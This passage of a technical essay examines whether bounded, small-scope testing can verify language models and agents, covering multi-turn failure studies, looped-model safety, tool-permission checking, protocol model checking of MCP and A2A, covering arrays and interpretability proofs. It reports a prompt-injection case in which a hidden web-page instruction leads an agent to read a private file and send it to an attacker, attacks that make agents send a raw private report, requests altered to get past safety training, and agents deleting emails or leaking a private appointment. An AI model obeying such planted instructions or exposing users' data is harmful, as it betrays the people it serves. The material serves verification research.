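| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.44 | 65% | 0.22 | 49% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40 | 62% | 0.18 | 45% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.36 | 55% | 0.13 | 38% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.28 | 46% | 0.08 | 30% |

For LLaMA-2, the lower bound on the share of conversations that stay safe fell to 5% at 15 turns and 2% at 20, while 28% and 22% of the trial conversations stayed safe. A guarantee that at least 2% of conversations stay safe would have no practical use, even if it were certain.

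It is not certain, because the inputs to the formulas are estimated from samples. For each mode, Liu and colleagues sampled 100 pairs of a conversation state and an edited message, ran the model, and calculated the share of safe results. That share estimates how often a typical edited message is safe, but p is defined by the worst message. A 50-character message has more than 10^16 versions with exactly five characters replaced, so a sample of 100 would almost certainly miss a few dangerous ones. AdaptDel, the voting method for classifiers, also relies on samples, but unlike this count of safe results, it has a theorem that turns the sampled vote share into a limit for the worst edit.

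Sample size matters even if we accept an average instead of the worst case. If all 100 sampled turns are safe, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that a turn is safe at least 97% of the time, which gives at least a 55% chance that 20 turns are all safe. Raising that to 90% would take about 570 samples with no failures, or about 1,420 for 50 turns. Liu and colleagues allow for sampling error in β, with a 5% chance of error for each mode. With four modes, the chance that at least one estimate is too high could be as much as 20%.

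The states are also a sample. The mathematics requires the modes to cover every safe state, but Liu and colleagues found the modes by grouping 500 harmless conversations. They acknowledge that hostile conversations may reach states outside those groups. Some of the harmless conversations may also fall outside every mode, because they drew each group's boundary to include only 90% of its members.

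More conversations stayed safe than the bound required, but this is only weak evidence that the bound is correct. A true worst-case bound should be lower than the results of any particular set of trials, so trials can refute a bound but can't confirm it. The verdicts also depend on the oracle, a list of refusal phrases and unsafe keywords. Replacing it with a trained classifier lowered LLaMA-2's bound at five turns from 0.36 to 0.33.

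The formal guarantee also excludes changes of meaning that take more than five character edits. That limit covers typing errors and a few altered words, but not most rewordings of a request or most different requests. Liu and colleagues say so, and note that their harder trials went beyond the limit. The scope is therefore five edits and k turns around a planned series of messages. "Estimated" would describe the result better than "certified".

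### The same task in one turn and in several

Limiting a conversation to a few turns is most useful if failures that appear in long conversations also appear in short ones. The best evidence comes from experiments that give a model the same task both in one message and split across several messages.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) split 600 instructions into pieces. One was an arithmetic problem about how long a child needs to make 60 snowballs. In the split version, the first message asked when the child would be ready, and later messages supplied the rate, the target and the number that melt. Another model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models, six kinds of task and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance fell by 39% on average. When the researchers listed all the pieces in one message, the models kept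 95.1% of their original performance, so rewording explains little of the loss.

Most of the drop came from inconsistency. Laban and Hayashi ran each task ten times and compared the best runs with the worst. Results in the best runs fell by 16%, but the gap between best and worst more than doubled. Removing the deliberate randomness from both the model and the simulated user still left a gap of about 30 points, because such systems are not fully repeatable in practice. A tester who assumes one fixed reply per history may therefore miss branches of the conversation tree that users will see.

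These models are now old, but Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, found a similar loss in more recent ones. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, 414 tasks in programming, database queries, tool calls and school mathematics. In some versions, the user added two messages about one of the requirements:

| How the task was given | Average accuracy |
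|---|---|
| One message | 91.73% |
| Spread over several turns | 55.43% |
| Spread out, with two clarifying questions | 51.00% |
| Spread out, with a change proposed and accepted | 49.88% |
| Spread out, with a change proposed and rejected | 47.37% |

Rejected changes lowered accuracy the most, even though they left the task unchanged. Having multiple turns is not the only cause, because accuracy also fell to 84.21% when a single message contained the whole task, the proposal and its rejection. In conversations where a rejected proposal caused a new error, about 60% of the wrong answers contained the rejected content.

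The averages hide large differences between tasks. GPT-5.6-Luna's accuracy fell only from 96% to 93% on programming but from 94% to 43% on database queries. Five of the eight models scored 42% or 43% on the split database tasks, although they differ a good deal in strength. This suggests that the way the tasks were split or scored contributed to the loss.

Other work raises further problems with measuring how much an extra turn lowers performance. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) objects that the original experiment shuffled the pieces, which could make a task incoherent, for instance by changing a variable before defining it. Laban and Hayashi, however, describe a simulated user that picked whichever piece fitted best. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) studies systems that look up documents to answer questions, and separates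 the effect of rewording from the effect of spreading the pieces over turns. With the lookup switched off, spreading the pieces over turns lowered the accuracy score by only 1.5 points out of 100.

The loss also depends on training. *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports drops of up to 65% and reduces them by training models to keep a short running memory of the conversation. The training method in *Found in Conversation* (2026) closed 75–100% of the gap on mathematics tasks. A result for a given number of turns therefore needs rechecking whenever the developer retrains the model.

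Some of these results fit a small-scope hypothesis for turns. Laban and Hayashi tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 31 instructions, each split into between two and eight pieces. Both models became much less reliable with two pieces, and finer splits made little further difference. *ToolTurns* (2026) tested agents on a request and two follow-ups, and every model's score fell more at the first follow-up than at the second. *ToolTurns* cautions that its judge did not see the tool results from earlier requests, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the conversation.

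But longer conversations can cause more failures. Chen and colleagues inserted up to four extra exchanges about the same requirement. The first caused the largest drop on average across four models, but accuracy generally kept falling. After four exchanges, accuracy was 8 points lower if the user had only asked for clarification, and 21 points lower if the user had proposed and rejected four changes. Limiting the scope to two turns would also miss the email deletions described earlier, since those sessions went wrong only after the context had grown past 100,000 tokens.

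All these figures are averages, so they don't show whether a short conversation would have exposed each failure. For the data structures, Marinov and colleagues counted how many planted faults at least one small input revealed. The equivalent here would be to check whether each task that fails at eight turns has a two-turn version that fails in the same way. None of these experiments includes that count.

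### Reasoning steps bound the run

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. The model produces this reasoning, whereas the user supplies the messages. Limiting the reasoning's length therefore bounds the execution but, unlike a limit on turns, doesn't reduce the set of inputs. Alloy has both kinds of bound, one on the number of objects and one on the length of a trace.

A run can also hit the cap before it finishes. If a tester stops a model after 1,000 reasoning tokens, there is no answer to judge. A clean result then covers only the runs that finished in time, and a model that goes wrong after 5,000 tokens would pass. An operator can close this gap by enforcing the same cap in the deployed product, with the same rule for what happens when the model reaches it, although forcing an early answer may cause failures that the uncapped model doesn't have. Limiting inputs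 in the same way is rarely practical, because a product that accepts only short questions would be much less useful.

Tokens give the most precise definition of reasoning length. Every run has an exact token count, and software can enforce a limit on it. But a model that samples could still produce 10^5000 different 1,000-token reasoning texts for a single prompt. A token count also doesn't measure progress, since one model may need 200 tokens for a calculation that another does in 50. More reasoning doesn't protect a model from the failures above either. Laban and Hayashi tested two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and their performance fell about as much as the other models' did. The reasoning models' replies were 33% longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions that the user hadn't made.

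Marked steps, such as numbered lines or separate paragraphs, are easier for a person to follow. They would suit a task with a fixed format, such as a proof in which each line applies one permitted rule. In ordinary prose, though, a step can be any length, so a limit of five steps still allows infinitely many texts unless each step also has a maximum length. The same reasoning could count as three steps or ten, depending on its layout. The written steps may also differ from the computation that produced the answer, in which case their number is a poor measure of how much work the network did.

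Internal loops avoid the problem of layout. A standard model passes each token through a fixed series of layers once. A looped model passes it through the same layers several times, and software can read out an answer after any loop. *Ouro*, a family of such models, uses up to four loops, so a tester can check every possible number of loops. If the loops account for nearly all the computation, generating a separate reply for each number takes about two and a half times as much computation as generating one reply with four loops.

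*Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often two Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, gave harmful replies after different numbers of loops. It used four collections of harmful requests, in their original wording and in versions altered to get past the model's safety training. With more loops, harmful replies to the original requests became less common, but harmful replies to the altered ones could become more common. On the larger model, harmful replies to the altered requests peaked at the third of four loops, so testing only the last loop would have missed the peak.

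Safety at one depth also did not predict safety at the next. After ordinary safety training, the smaller model gave few harmful replies at two loops but many more at three and four. Wang and colleagues then developed a training method that treats the depths together. On the larger model, it cut the average rate of harmful replies to altered requests from about 45% to 10%. The smaller model trained this way still went from a safe reply at one depth to a harmful one at the next in 1.83% of comparisons on one of the collections.

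The number of loops is therefore a well-defined size with a very small range, but there is no sign that testing the shallowest setting reveals the failures of deeper ones. This measure applies only to looped models, and checking all four depths for one prompt doesn't show how the model behaves on other prompts. There are also only four cases per prompt only if the whole reply uses the same depth. If software chose a depth separately for each token, a 200-token reply would have 4^200 (about 10^120) possible patterns of depth.

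### Human task time

Size could also mean the time a task takes a person. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses this to measure progress. It defines a model's time horizon as the time skilled people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. This makes it possible to compare tasks as different as fixing a bug and analysing a dataset, even if they take very different numbers of tokens or turns.

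A five-minute limit doesn't define a finite set of tasks, however. It includes answering a question about any short document, and nobody can list all short documents or all questions about them. It also includes tasks with huge inputs, since a person can search a million-line file for one name without reading the rest. Whether a task falls within the limit depends on who does it and with which tools, so two testers could reasonably disagree about borderline tasks.

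A time horizon is also an average over a sample of tasks. A model with a horizon of several hours can still fail some tasks that take a person a minute, and the horizon doesn't show which ones. Nor does task time measure the harm a mistake can do, since deleting someone's emails takes seconds. Task time is better suited to dividing a test set into bands, so that testers can report failures separately for tasks that take a minute, an hour or a day. They would still be testing only a sample of the possible tasks in each band.

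## Can size mean the number of tools or agents?

A developer gives an agent a list of tools, such as "read file" or "send e-mail". A tester can count the tools on the list, the calls in a run and the agents in a system. These counts look like promising scope parameters because they are whole numbers and the structures they describe resemble the objects and links Alloy handles well.

### Counting tool calls

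With m tools and c calls, there are m^c possible sequences of tool names. Ten tools and six calls give 10^6, or a million, sequences, and allowing fewer than six calls adds about 111,000 more. If each of the ten tools is optional, there are also 2^10 = 1,024 possible toolsets, including the empty one.

A tester may not need to check every toolset. Suppose the only question is whether the surrounding software could ever allow a forbidden sequence of calls, and adding a tool doesn't change the rules for the others. Any sequence possible with a smaller toolset is also possible with all ten tools, because the agent can ignore the extra ones, so checking the full set covers the other 1,023 toolsets. This argument fails for the model's own behaviour. Descriptions of the available tools are part of the model's input, so removing a tool it never calls still changes that input and may change what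 the model does next.

Some known failures need only two tools. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case reported by the security group Snyk Labs, in which an agent had one tool that fetched web pages and another that could read local files. A hidden instruction on a web page led the agent to read a private file and then use the web tool to send its contents to the attacker. Each call was valid on its own, so testing each tool separately would have missed the problem. This gives some reason to expect failures at small sizes, but a few reported incidents can't show how many other failures need three or more tools.

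### Arguments, results and tools that do everything

*Bounded Agents* (2026) explains that a tool call consists of an operation and a set of parameters, such as the recipient and text of an e-mail. A sequence of tool names omits the parameters, which are most of what matters. For example, "search, read, send" describes both an agent that sends a colleague the right document and one that sends a stranger a medical record. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 100-token text alone has 10^500 possible values.

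Tool results cause the same problem, and they can affect the order of the calls. A limit of six calls therefore keeps the number of sequences of tool names small but does little to limit the number of possible inputs.

Tools are easier to test fully when their parameters have fixed options. A tool that books one of 12 rooms for one day in the coming year allows 12 × 365 = 4,380 different calls, and a tester could run them all. But many useful tools need free text, which allows too many different calls to test them all.

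The number of tools also depends on how the developer divides up the work. A developer can replace ten tools with one that has a parameter for choosing among the ten operations, and the agent can still do exactly the same things. In the extreme case, an agent whose only tool runs any command on a computer can do almost anything the computer can do. Counting the distinct calls that the rules permit, including their parameters, avoids this problem, but that count is finite only if every parameter has a finite set of values.

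### Counting who can message whom

When several agents work together, the obvious structure to count is the network of which agents can message which others. Among n agents there are n(n − 1) possible one-way links. Each link is either present or absent, as with the pairs in an Alloy relation, so there are 2^(n(n−1)) possible networks. Five agents have 20 possible links and therefore 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible networks.

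If the agents are interchangeable, networks that differ only in how the agents are labeled count as one. For example, two agents can be linked in four ways: no link, a link from 1 to 2, a link from 2 to 1, and links in both directions. The two networks with a single link differ only in their labels, so there are three distinct networks.

| Agents | Directed networks | Networks if the agents are interchangeable |
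|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 64 | 16 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 218 |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 9,608 |
| 6 | about 1.07 billion | 1,540,944 |

As with five objects in Alloy, symmetry can reduce the count for five agents by a factor of at most 5! = 120. The actual factor is about 109 because some relabellings leave a network unchanged.

Systems can be far larger than this. In August 2026, METR reported on a single evaluation with about 1,200 agents. That many agents have 1,438,800 possible links, which gives about 10^433,000 possible networks. Removing every duplicate would divide this number by at most 1,200!, or about 10^3176, leaving more than 10^429,000.

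### When agents are interchangeable

Two agents are interchangeable if swapping them throughout a case changes nothing that matters. They need the same model, instructions, tools, permissions and starting context. Even the line "You are agent 3" in the instructions breaks this symmetry, because the number is part of the model's input. Random sampling preserves it, because two copies may give different replies but each has the same probability of giving any particular reply.

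Many systems fail these conditions by design. Meyerson and Qiu (2025), in *Position*, describe a popular approach in which developers give each agent the role of an employee in a human organisation. In their example, a quality assurance engineer looks for bugs and a debugging specialist fixes them. A tester can still swap agents that share a role, but the saving shrinks quickly as roles multiply. For five agents, the counts are:

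| Roles | Networks to check |
|---|---|
| Five identical agents | 9,608 |
| One coordinator and four identical workers | 45,960 |
| One coordinator, two identical searchers and two identical writers | 266,496 |
| Five different roles | 1,048,576 |

Identical agents also stop being interchangeable once their histories differ. Suppose five copies of an agent have just started and one receives a document. It doesn't matter which one, so this is a single case. The next message has two cases, because it can go to the agent that has read the document or to one of the four that haven't. After all five have read different documents, the next message has five cases.

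If two agents start out identical, "Agent 1 read the report and agent 2 read the invoice" is still equivalent to the reverse. But for five agents, removing such duplicates reduces the number of combinations by at most a factor of 120, while the number of possible histories grows with every step. With 1,000 possible histories per agent, there are 10^15 combinations, or about 8.4 × 10^12 after removing the duplicates. If the agents start with different saved memories, this reduction disappears.

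### Checking the rules instead of the model

One way to make small scopes useful is to leave the model's decisions out of the check. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes verification systems that treat the model's choices as unpredictable. The checker tracks facts such as which calls the agent has made and whether it has exceeded its budget, and at every step it explores every call the rules permit.

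A clean result then holds for any model, even one following an attacker's hidden instructions, provided that the real software enforces the rules and matches the checker's description. The result covers only the permission and routing rules, so it doesn't show which permitted calls a model will choose or whether an e-mail to the right person contains a false statement. A counterexample shows that the rules allow a path to failure, but not that any model will take it.

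*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses Alloy itself in this way. Its example is a calendar agent with three tools, which list events, change an event and send an e-mail. In one scenario, a user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its e-mail to a colleague.

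The Alloy model labels data as private or public and describes which tools the data may reach. When the model had no policies, the analyser quickly found sequences in which private data ended up in an external e-mail. With the policies and confirmation steps, it found none, and the agent could still create an event, move it and notify the participants. Doshi and colleagues don't state the length of the sequences or the number of objects they allowed, so it is hard to judge how much this result covers.

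Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) give exact bounds in *Agenra*. Their agent has six tools and must send the public parts of a private report to Alice once. The rules require that the text has passed through a tool that removes private fields, that the address comes from a designated directory, and that a reviewer has approved the exact call. A search program tries every permitted order of calls, using the same functions that enforce the rules when the agent runs.

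The number of cases stays finite because the agent doesn't write the e-mail's text or address itself. It can only point to results that earlier calls have stored. At each step, the search tries every way of using those results as parameters, along with every listed outcome of each call, including errors and a failed send. Each permitted call or approval counts as one event:

| Longest run | Sends allowed | States visited | Time | Result |
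|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 events | 1 | 66,575 | 0.8 seconds | no violation |
| 8 events | 1 | 12,334,711 | 154 seconds | no violation |
| 8 events | 2 | 12,334,747 | 159 seconds | second e-mail sent |

The search also found no violation at four and five events, but the program labels those results vacuous because a correct delivery takes at least six events. The agent has to read the report, remove the private fields, look up Alice's record, extract her address, obtain approval and send the e-mail. A second e-mail needs another approval and another send, which brings the total to eight, so a scope of six or seven would have missed the failure in the last row.

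Adding two events multiplied the search time by almost 200. At that rate, searching ten events would take about eight hours, and searching twelve would take about two months. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues therefore describe the method as limited to small workflows.

In their experiment with an earlier version of the rules, when the rules were not enforced, attacks led a Qwen model to send the raw report in 15 of 20 runs and a model called Hermes to do so in one of 20. Enforcing the rules reduced both numbers to zero but did not change how often the models completed the task properly, which was five of 20 runs for Qwen and ten for Hermes.

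*Agenra* also shows why a tester who has checked the most generous permissions may still need to check stricter ones. Suppose one permission lets an agent delete file B once, a second lets it delete file A once, and the software uses the first permission that fits. The agent can delete A and then B. If a developer widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses it up, and the agent can no longer delete B. However, the agent can now delete A twice, which the old rules prevented.

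### Small models of agent protocols

Protocols are shared rules for how agents reach tools and exchange messages. Zheng and colleagues checked five of them with TLA+, a language for describing a system as states and steps, and TLC, a program that searches the possible sequences of steps. They limited the searches to 12 operations and set other small bounds for each protocol. These are some of the security checks they ran on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and the Agent-to-Agent Protocol (A2A):

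| Protocol | Other bounds | Checks that failed |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | 3 sessions, 3 tools, 8 messages | 7 of 9 |
| A2A | 4 agents, 3 capabilities, 8 messages | 4 of 6 |
| MCP joined to A2A | 2 sessions, 3 agents, 3 capabilities, 8 messages | 7 of 9 |
| MCP joined to a second MCP connection | 8 messages | 5 of 7 |

TLC found each of these failures in under five minutes. In one A2A sequence, an agent passes a capability to another, and an attacker then passes it on with wider authority than the original grant. The A2A specification does not limit how far authority can grow as agents pass it on.

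Across the five protocols, 35 of the 45 checks that applied found a problem in the specification, and tests on real software confirmed 12 of these problems. Many of the 35 are missing safeguards that the researchers consider necessary but the specification never required, rather than violations of a protocol's own rules. In eight combinations of two protocols, 30 of 43 security requirements failed.

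Zheng and colleagues argue that larger bounds mostly add symmetric versions of the same cases and are not needed to demonstrate the failures they report. That is reasonable for the failures they found, but it supports the checks that passed less well. A search limited to 12 operations can find only failures that take 12 or fewer, so finding many small failures doesn't show that large ones are rare. To find out, one would have to repeat the searches with larger bounds and see whether new kinds of failure appeared. The team also never joined three protocols at once, because that would have multiplied the number of states. They caution that their results are not proofs about systems of unlimited size.

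### A combined scope for an e-mail agent

A scope that also tests the model's choices has to limit the text the model reads, for example with templates. Suppose a tester writes 50 templates for user messages, such as "Forward the last message from [name] to [name]", and 20 for tool results, such as an inbox with one unread invoice. If each turn contains one message and one tool result, there are 50 × 20 = 1,000 combinations per turn and 1,000^3 = 10^9 over three turns.

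The costs below assume that a 7-billion-parameter model reads a 200-token tool result and writes 200 tokens in each turn, with one fixed output for each history. They use the same Grok 4 rates as before.

| Turns | Combinations | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | under a cent |
| 2 | 10^6 | about $6 |
| 3 | 10^9 | about $5,500 |
| 4 | 10^12 | about $5.5 million |

Three turns are few enough to test exhaustively, and the tester could check all billion runs against an exact rule such as "the agent never forwards mail to an address outside the company". The scope combines limits on turns, messages and tool results, much as an Alloy scope can set a different limit for each type of object. The tester can leave out impossible combinations, such as search results in a turn where the agent made no search.

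A test that finds no failures in the billion combinations covers all messages of these kinds only if every wording of a template would lead to the same verdict. The tester runs one wording of each template and assumes that changing the names, phrasing or spelling would make no difference. That may be false, since a model can respond differently to "Please forward this to Ana" and "fwd to ana pls". The assumption is weakest for tool results that contain text from strangers, because an attacker will look for a wording that the template doesn't represent.

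Each three-turn run involves six templates, so testing the assumption with two wordings of each template would multiply the number of runs by 2^6 = 64 and raise the cost to about $350,000. Even then, the test would cover only two wordings of each template.

The assumption is much safer for the surrounding software. If a permission check looks only at the tool's name and the recipient's address, the wording of the e-mail can't affect its decision. One template can then represent every possible text, and the tester can confirm this by reading the code.

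### Covering pairs instead of every combination

When there are too many combinations to run, a tester can instead cover every small group of settings. A factor is anything the tester can vary, such as whether a tool is available. A covering array of strength t is a set of tests in which every combination of settings of any t factors appears at least once. An array of strength two covers every pair of settings from different factors. If t equals the number of factors, the array contains every combination.

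Ten on-off factors have 1,024 combinations, but six tests are enough to cover every pair. Let the factors be ten optional tools, A to J:

| Test | Tools available |
|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 3 | A, B, C, G, H, I |
| 4 | A, D, E, G, H, J |
| 5 | B, D, F, G, I, J |
| 6 | C, E, F, H, I, J |

Each tool is available in three of the last five tests, and no two tools have the same three. There are exactly ten ways to choose three tests out of five, one for each tool. Any two groups of three must overlap because there are only five tests, so every pair of tools is available together at least once. Since the groups differ, each tool in a pair is also available at least once without the other. Both are missing in test 1.

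These six tests would expose a failure that always occurs when two particular tools are both available, but they could miss one that needs three. For instance, no test includes tools A, B and J together. Any three tools have eight on-off combinations, so no set of six tests can cover them all.

The e-mail agent's three turns have six factors: three messages with 50 options each and three tool results with 20 each. Covering every pair of options from different factors takes at least 50 × 50 = 2,500 tests, because any two messages have that many combinations. A simple construction uses 53 × 53 = 2,809. It gives each test a different pair of numbers, a and b, each from 0 to 52, and numbers the factors from 0 to 5. The remainder when a + c × b is divided by 53 selects the option for factor c. Because 53 is prime, the remainders for any two factors determine a and b, so every pair of remainders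 for those factors occurs in exactly one test. If a remainder doesn't correspond to an option, the tester can use any option for that factor instead.

That reduces a billion runs to fewer than 3,000, which would cost a few cents. But these tests give poor coverage of anything that depends on three choices. For example, a failure might happen only when the first turn contains an instruction to wait, the second contains a particular e-mail and the third contains "continue". There are 50 × 20 × 50 = 50,000 combinations of those three choices, and 2,809 tests can cover at most 6% of them. Covering them all would take at least 50,000 tests, and covering all the combinations for every set of three choices would take at least 125,000.

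The constraints mentioned above make the arrays harder to build, since every test has to be possible. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example with 36 combinations, of which 34 are valid. It also lists several programs that generate covering arrays, including ACTS and PICT.

### How many factors does a failure need?

Covering arrays rest on an idea similar to the small-scope hypothesis, that most failures depend on only a few factors. The best-known evidence comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Kuhn and colleagues studied how many conditions had to combine to trigger reported failures in real software. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo found that relatively few were enough, and that none of the failures they analysed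 needed more than six. That limit is not guaranteed to hold for all software. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) points out that a fault may depend on more factors than the array's strength, so testers usually combine covering arrays with other methods, such as random testing.

Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, applied covering arrays to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They altered the image in five ways, such as blurring it, and the question in five ways, such as adding typing errors. Each alteration had four strengths, so every question had 20 × 20 = 400 combinations of one image change and one text change. They ran all 400 for 1,500 questions on four models, so they could measure what a smaller set of tests would have missed.

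Testing one change at a time missed failures that appeared when changes were combined. Among the questions that Qwen2.5-VL answered correctly in their original form and under all 40 single changes, 28.7% failed under at least one combination. The figure for Qwen3-VL was 25.8%. Only about 0.5% of the combination runs on these questions failed for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.4% for Qwen3-VL, so an average over all runs would have hidden the problem.

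For the covering arrays, Wan and Wang used four factors: the type of image change, its strength, the type of text change and its strength. The smallest array that covers every pair has 25 tests. They compared it with other ways of choosing 25 tests and counted how many of the vulnerable questions each one found:

| How the 25 tests were chosen | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
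| Covering arrays, average of 64 designs | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Combinations that most often broke other models | 80% | 80% |

The covering arrays beat random choice but lost to the rule of trying the strongest changes first. Wan and Wang explain that the failures occurred at particular combinations of all four factors, and that covering every pair doesn't guarantee testing those combinations early. Trying the strongest changes didn't find every failure either. A question that passed all 25 combinations with both changes at full strength still had a 14% chance of failing another combination on Qwen2.5-VL and an 11% chance on Qwen3-VL. One reason is that the stronger versions didn't simply add to the weaker ones. A stronger text change could put its typing errors in different words, so a question could pass the strongest version and fail a milder one.

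The models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and another language model judged most of the answers that didn't match a reference exactly. When Wan and Wang reran the failures of the two Qwen models, about 90% happened again, so random variation explains little of the result. The experiment covers only two simultaneous changes to a single question, while an agent that reads several messages and tool results has many more factors that could combine.

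## Can a bounded set be covered without running every member?

Testing every pair of settings keeps the number of tests small but leaves most combinations untested. SAT solvers and neural network verifiers can cover more cases by proving that a whole group must turn out the same way. Researchers have tried to cover whole sets in other ways, such as working out how a particular network computes its answers and using that knowledge to prove the answers correct for many inputs at once. They have also fixed a single prompt and searched the possible replies in order of probability.

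### How a small network picks the largest number

Max-of-K, the toy task of picking the largest of K numbers, is the clearest test of the first approach. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers on it from different random starting points. Each input was a sequence of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, so the vocabulary had 64 tokens and there were 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs. Running them all is feasible and takes about 2^47 FLOP (1.4 × 10^14). The networks were right on 99.92% of inputs on average, and the researchers could compare every proof that used less compute with this figure.

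Each network has a single attention layer, which gives the four tokens weights that add up to 1. Each token then adds to the scores of the 64 possible answers in proportion to its weight. The last token also affects the scores through a path that bypasses attention.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned. Here the algorithm is simple. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention by about 3.4, and each token mainly raises the score of its own number. If the input is 10, 50, 48, 12, the model outputs 50 because that token gets about 92% of the attention, roughly 12 times as much as 48, and the other two get almost none.

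This description is only approximately true of any real network. For example, the position of a number has a slight effect, and so does the direct path. A proof has to account for all such deviations, however small.

### Grouping the inputs

The most useful proof in the study checks a small set of simple inputs and shows that the rest follow from them. For the input 50, 48, 30, 12, ignoring the effect of position, a wrong answer's lead over 50 can be rescaled into a sum of separate contributions from the four tokens without changing which answer is ahead. If, for some wrong answer, 50 and 12 together contribute −10, 48 contributes 3 and 30 contributes 1, the lead is −6, so that answer loses to 50.

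Two simpler inputs have the same number in both middle places. With 48 in both, the lead is −10 + 3 + 3 = −4. With 30 in both, it is −10 + 1 + 1 = −8. The lead for the mixed input is halfway between these two, and it would be halfway regardless of the contributions. If all wrong answers lose on both simpler inputs, they must also lose on the mixed one, so there is no need to run it.

The proof therefore checks only "pure" inputs, which contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other value. Ignoring order, there are about 179,000 of these, compared with 16.8 million inputs in all. The proof accounts for position by assuming whichever order is worst for the network. It also calculates each token's attention and score contributions once and reuses them. The calculation takes about 2^25 FLOP, roughly four million times less than running every input.

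On average, the proof guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.31%. The network is correct on every input the proof covers, but about 790,000 inputs are left uncovered, although the average network gets only about 13,000 wrong. When a pure input fails, or might fail in its worst order, the proof can't cover any of the mixed inputs that depend on it. With so few inputs, a tester could run the remaining ones.

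### Why shorter proofs guarantee less

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, most of them attempts to avoid going through every combination of three tokens. A selection shows what the savings cost:

| Proof | FLOP | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check the pure inputs | 2^25 | 95.31% |
| Check only pairs of tokens at a time | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging step described below | 2^21 | 34.9% |
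| Pairs only, with attention and the direct path simplified too | 2^21 | 28.3% |

The guarantee weakens because the proof treats related parts of a calculation separately, which is also why interval bounds on perturbation balls become loose. Suppose a network's margin is the sum of two parts that both depend on the same token. The parts are 0 and 10 for one token and 10 and 0 for another, so the margin is always 10. A proof that takes the lowest value of each part separately gets 0 + 0 = 0 and can't show that the network is right.

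The averaging step recovers some of this loss. In the simplest version of the example, the second part depends only on the shared token, so the proof can move it into the first part before looking for the minimum. The combined part is then 10 for both tokens, and the proof gives the right answer. In general, the second part also varies with another token, so the proof moves its average over that token and treats only the remaining variation separately. This works well when the variation is small, and it raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

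In these networks, the tendency to give larger numbers more attention is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern in the attention table, so a proof can replace the whole table with that one pattern with little error. But the table is the product of four smaller tables of learned numbers. If the proof instead simplifies each of those four and assumes that their errors combine in the worst possible way, the error limit becomes orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the guarantee worthless.

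In practice the errors mostly cancel or stay small. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for this, and without one a proof has to allow for errors that neither cancel nor stay small. This is a serious obstacle for deep networks, where errors can build up over many more stages.

### Longer inputs and larger networks

The same method scales well with the length of the input. These are the averages for longer sequences, still with a vocabulary of 64:

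| Numbers in the input | FLOP to run every input | FLOP for the proof | Actual accuracy | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2^47 | 2^25 | 99.92% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 2^54 | 2^26 | 99.90% | 94.1% |
| 10 | 2^86 | 2^28 | 99.88% | 91.4% |
| 20 | 2^148 | 2^29 | 99.5% | 88.4% |

For inputs longer than four numbers, the actual accuracy is estimated from samples. Running every 20-number input would take 2^148 FLOP, about 7 × 10^17 times the computation used to train Grok 4. The proof took less than two minutes, but it leaves 11.6% of the inputs unaccounted for. That is about 1.5 × 10^35 inputs, and no tester could run them all.

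A large vocabulary isn't the main obstacle either. The computation needed for the proof grows with the cube of the vocabulary size and the square of the input length. For a network of the same design with a 100,000-token vocabulary and 20-token inputs, the proof would take a few times 10^18 FLOP, or between one and two hours on an H100 chip.

Finding a language model that the proof applies to would be much harder. The halfway argument works because the network has one layer, so each token's contribution is separate from the others. In a second layer, the attention weights would depend on mixtures that the first layer had made. The proof also needs an exact rule for the right answer, which open-ended questions rarely have.

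Gross and colleagues call it an open question whether the approach can scale to larger models, and say that much depends on whether interpretability itself can scale. Their planned next step was only a one-layer network with an added block of ordinary neurons, trained to add numbers and take the remainder.

### Probability as a scope parameter

The second approach takes one prompt and bounds the replies by their probability. It doesn't require an account of how the network works. A reply's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, including the special token that ends it. A scope with threshold e contains every complete reply more probable than e.

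The set of complete replies with probability above a threshold e is always finite. It has fewer than 1/e members, because the probabilities of all complete replies add up to at most 1. At a threshold of 0.001, it contains fewer than 1,000 replies, whether they are 20 tokens long or 2,000. Nearly all of the 10^1000 possible 200-token replies are too improbable to be included.

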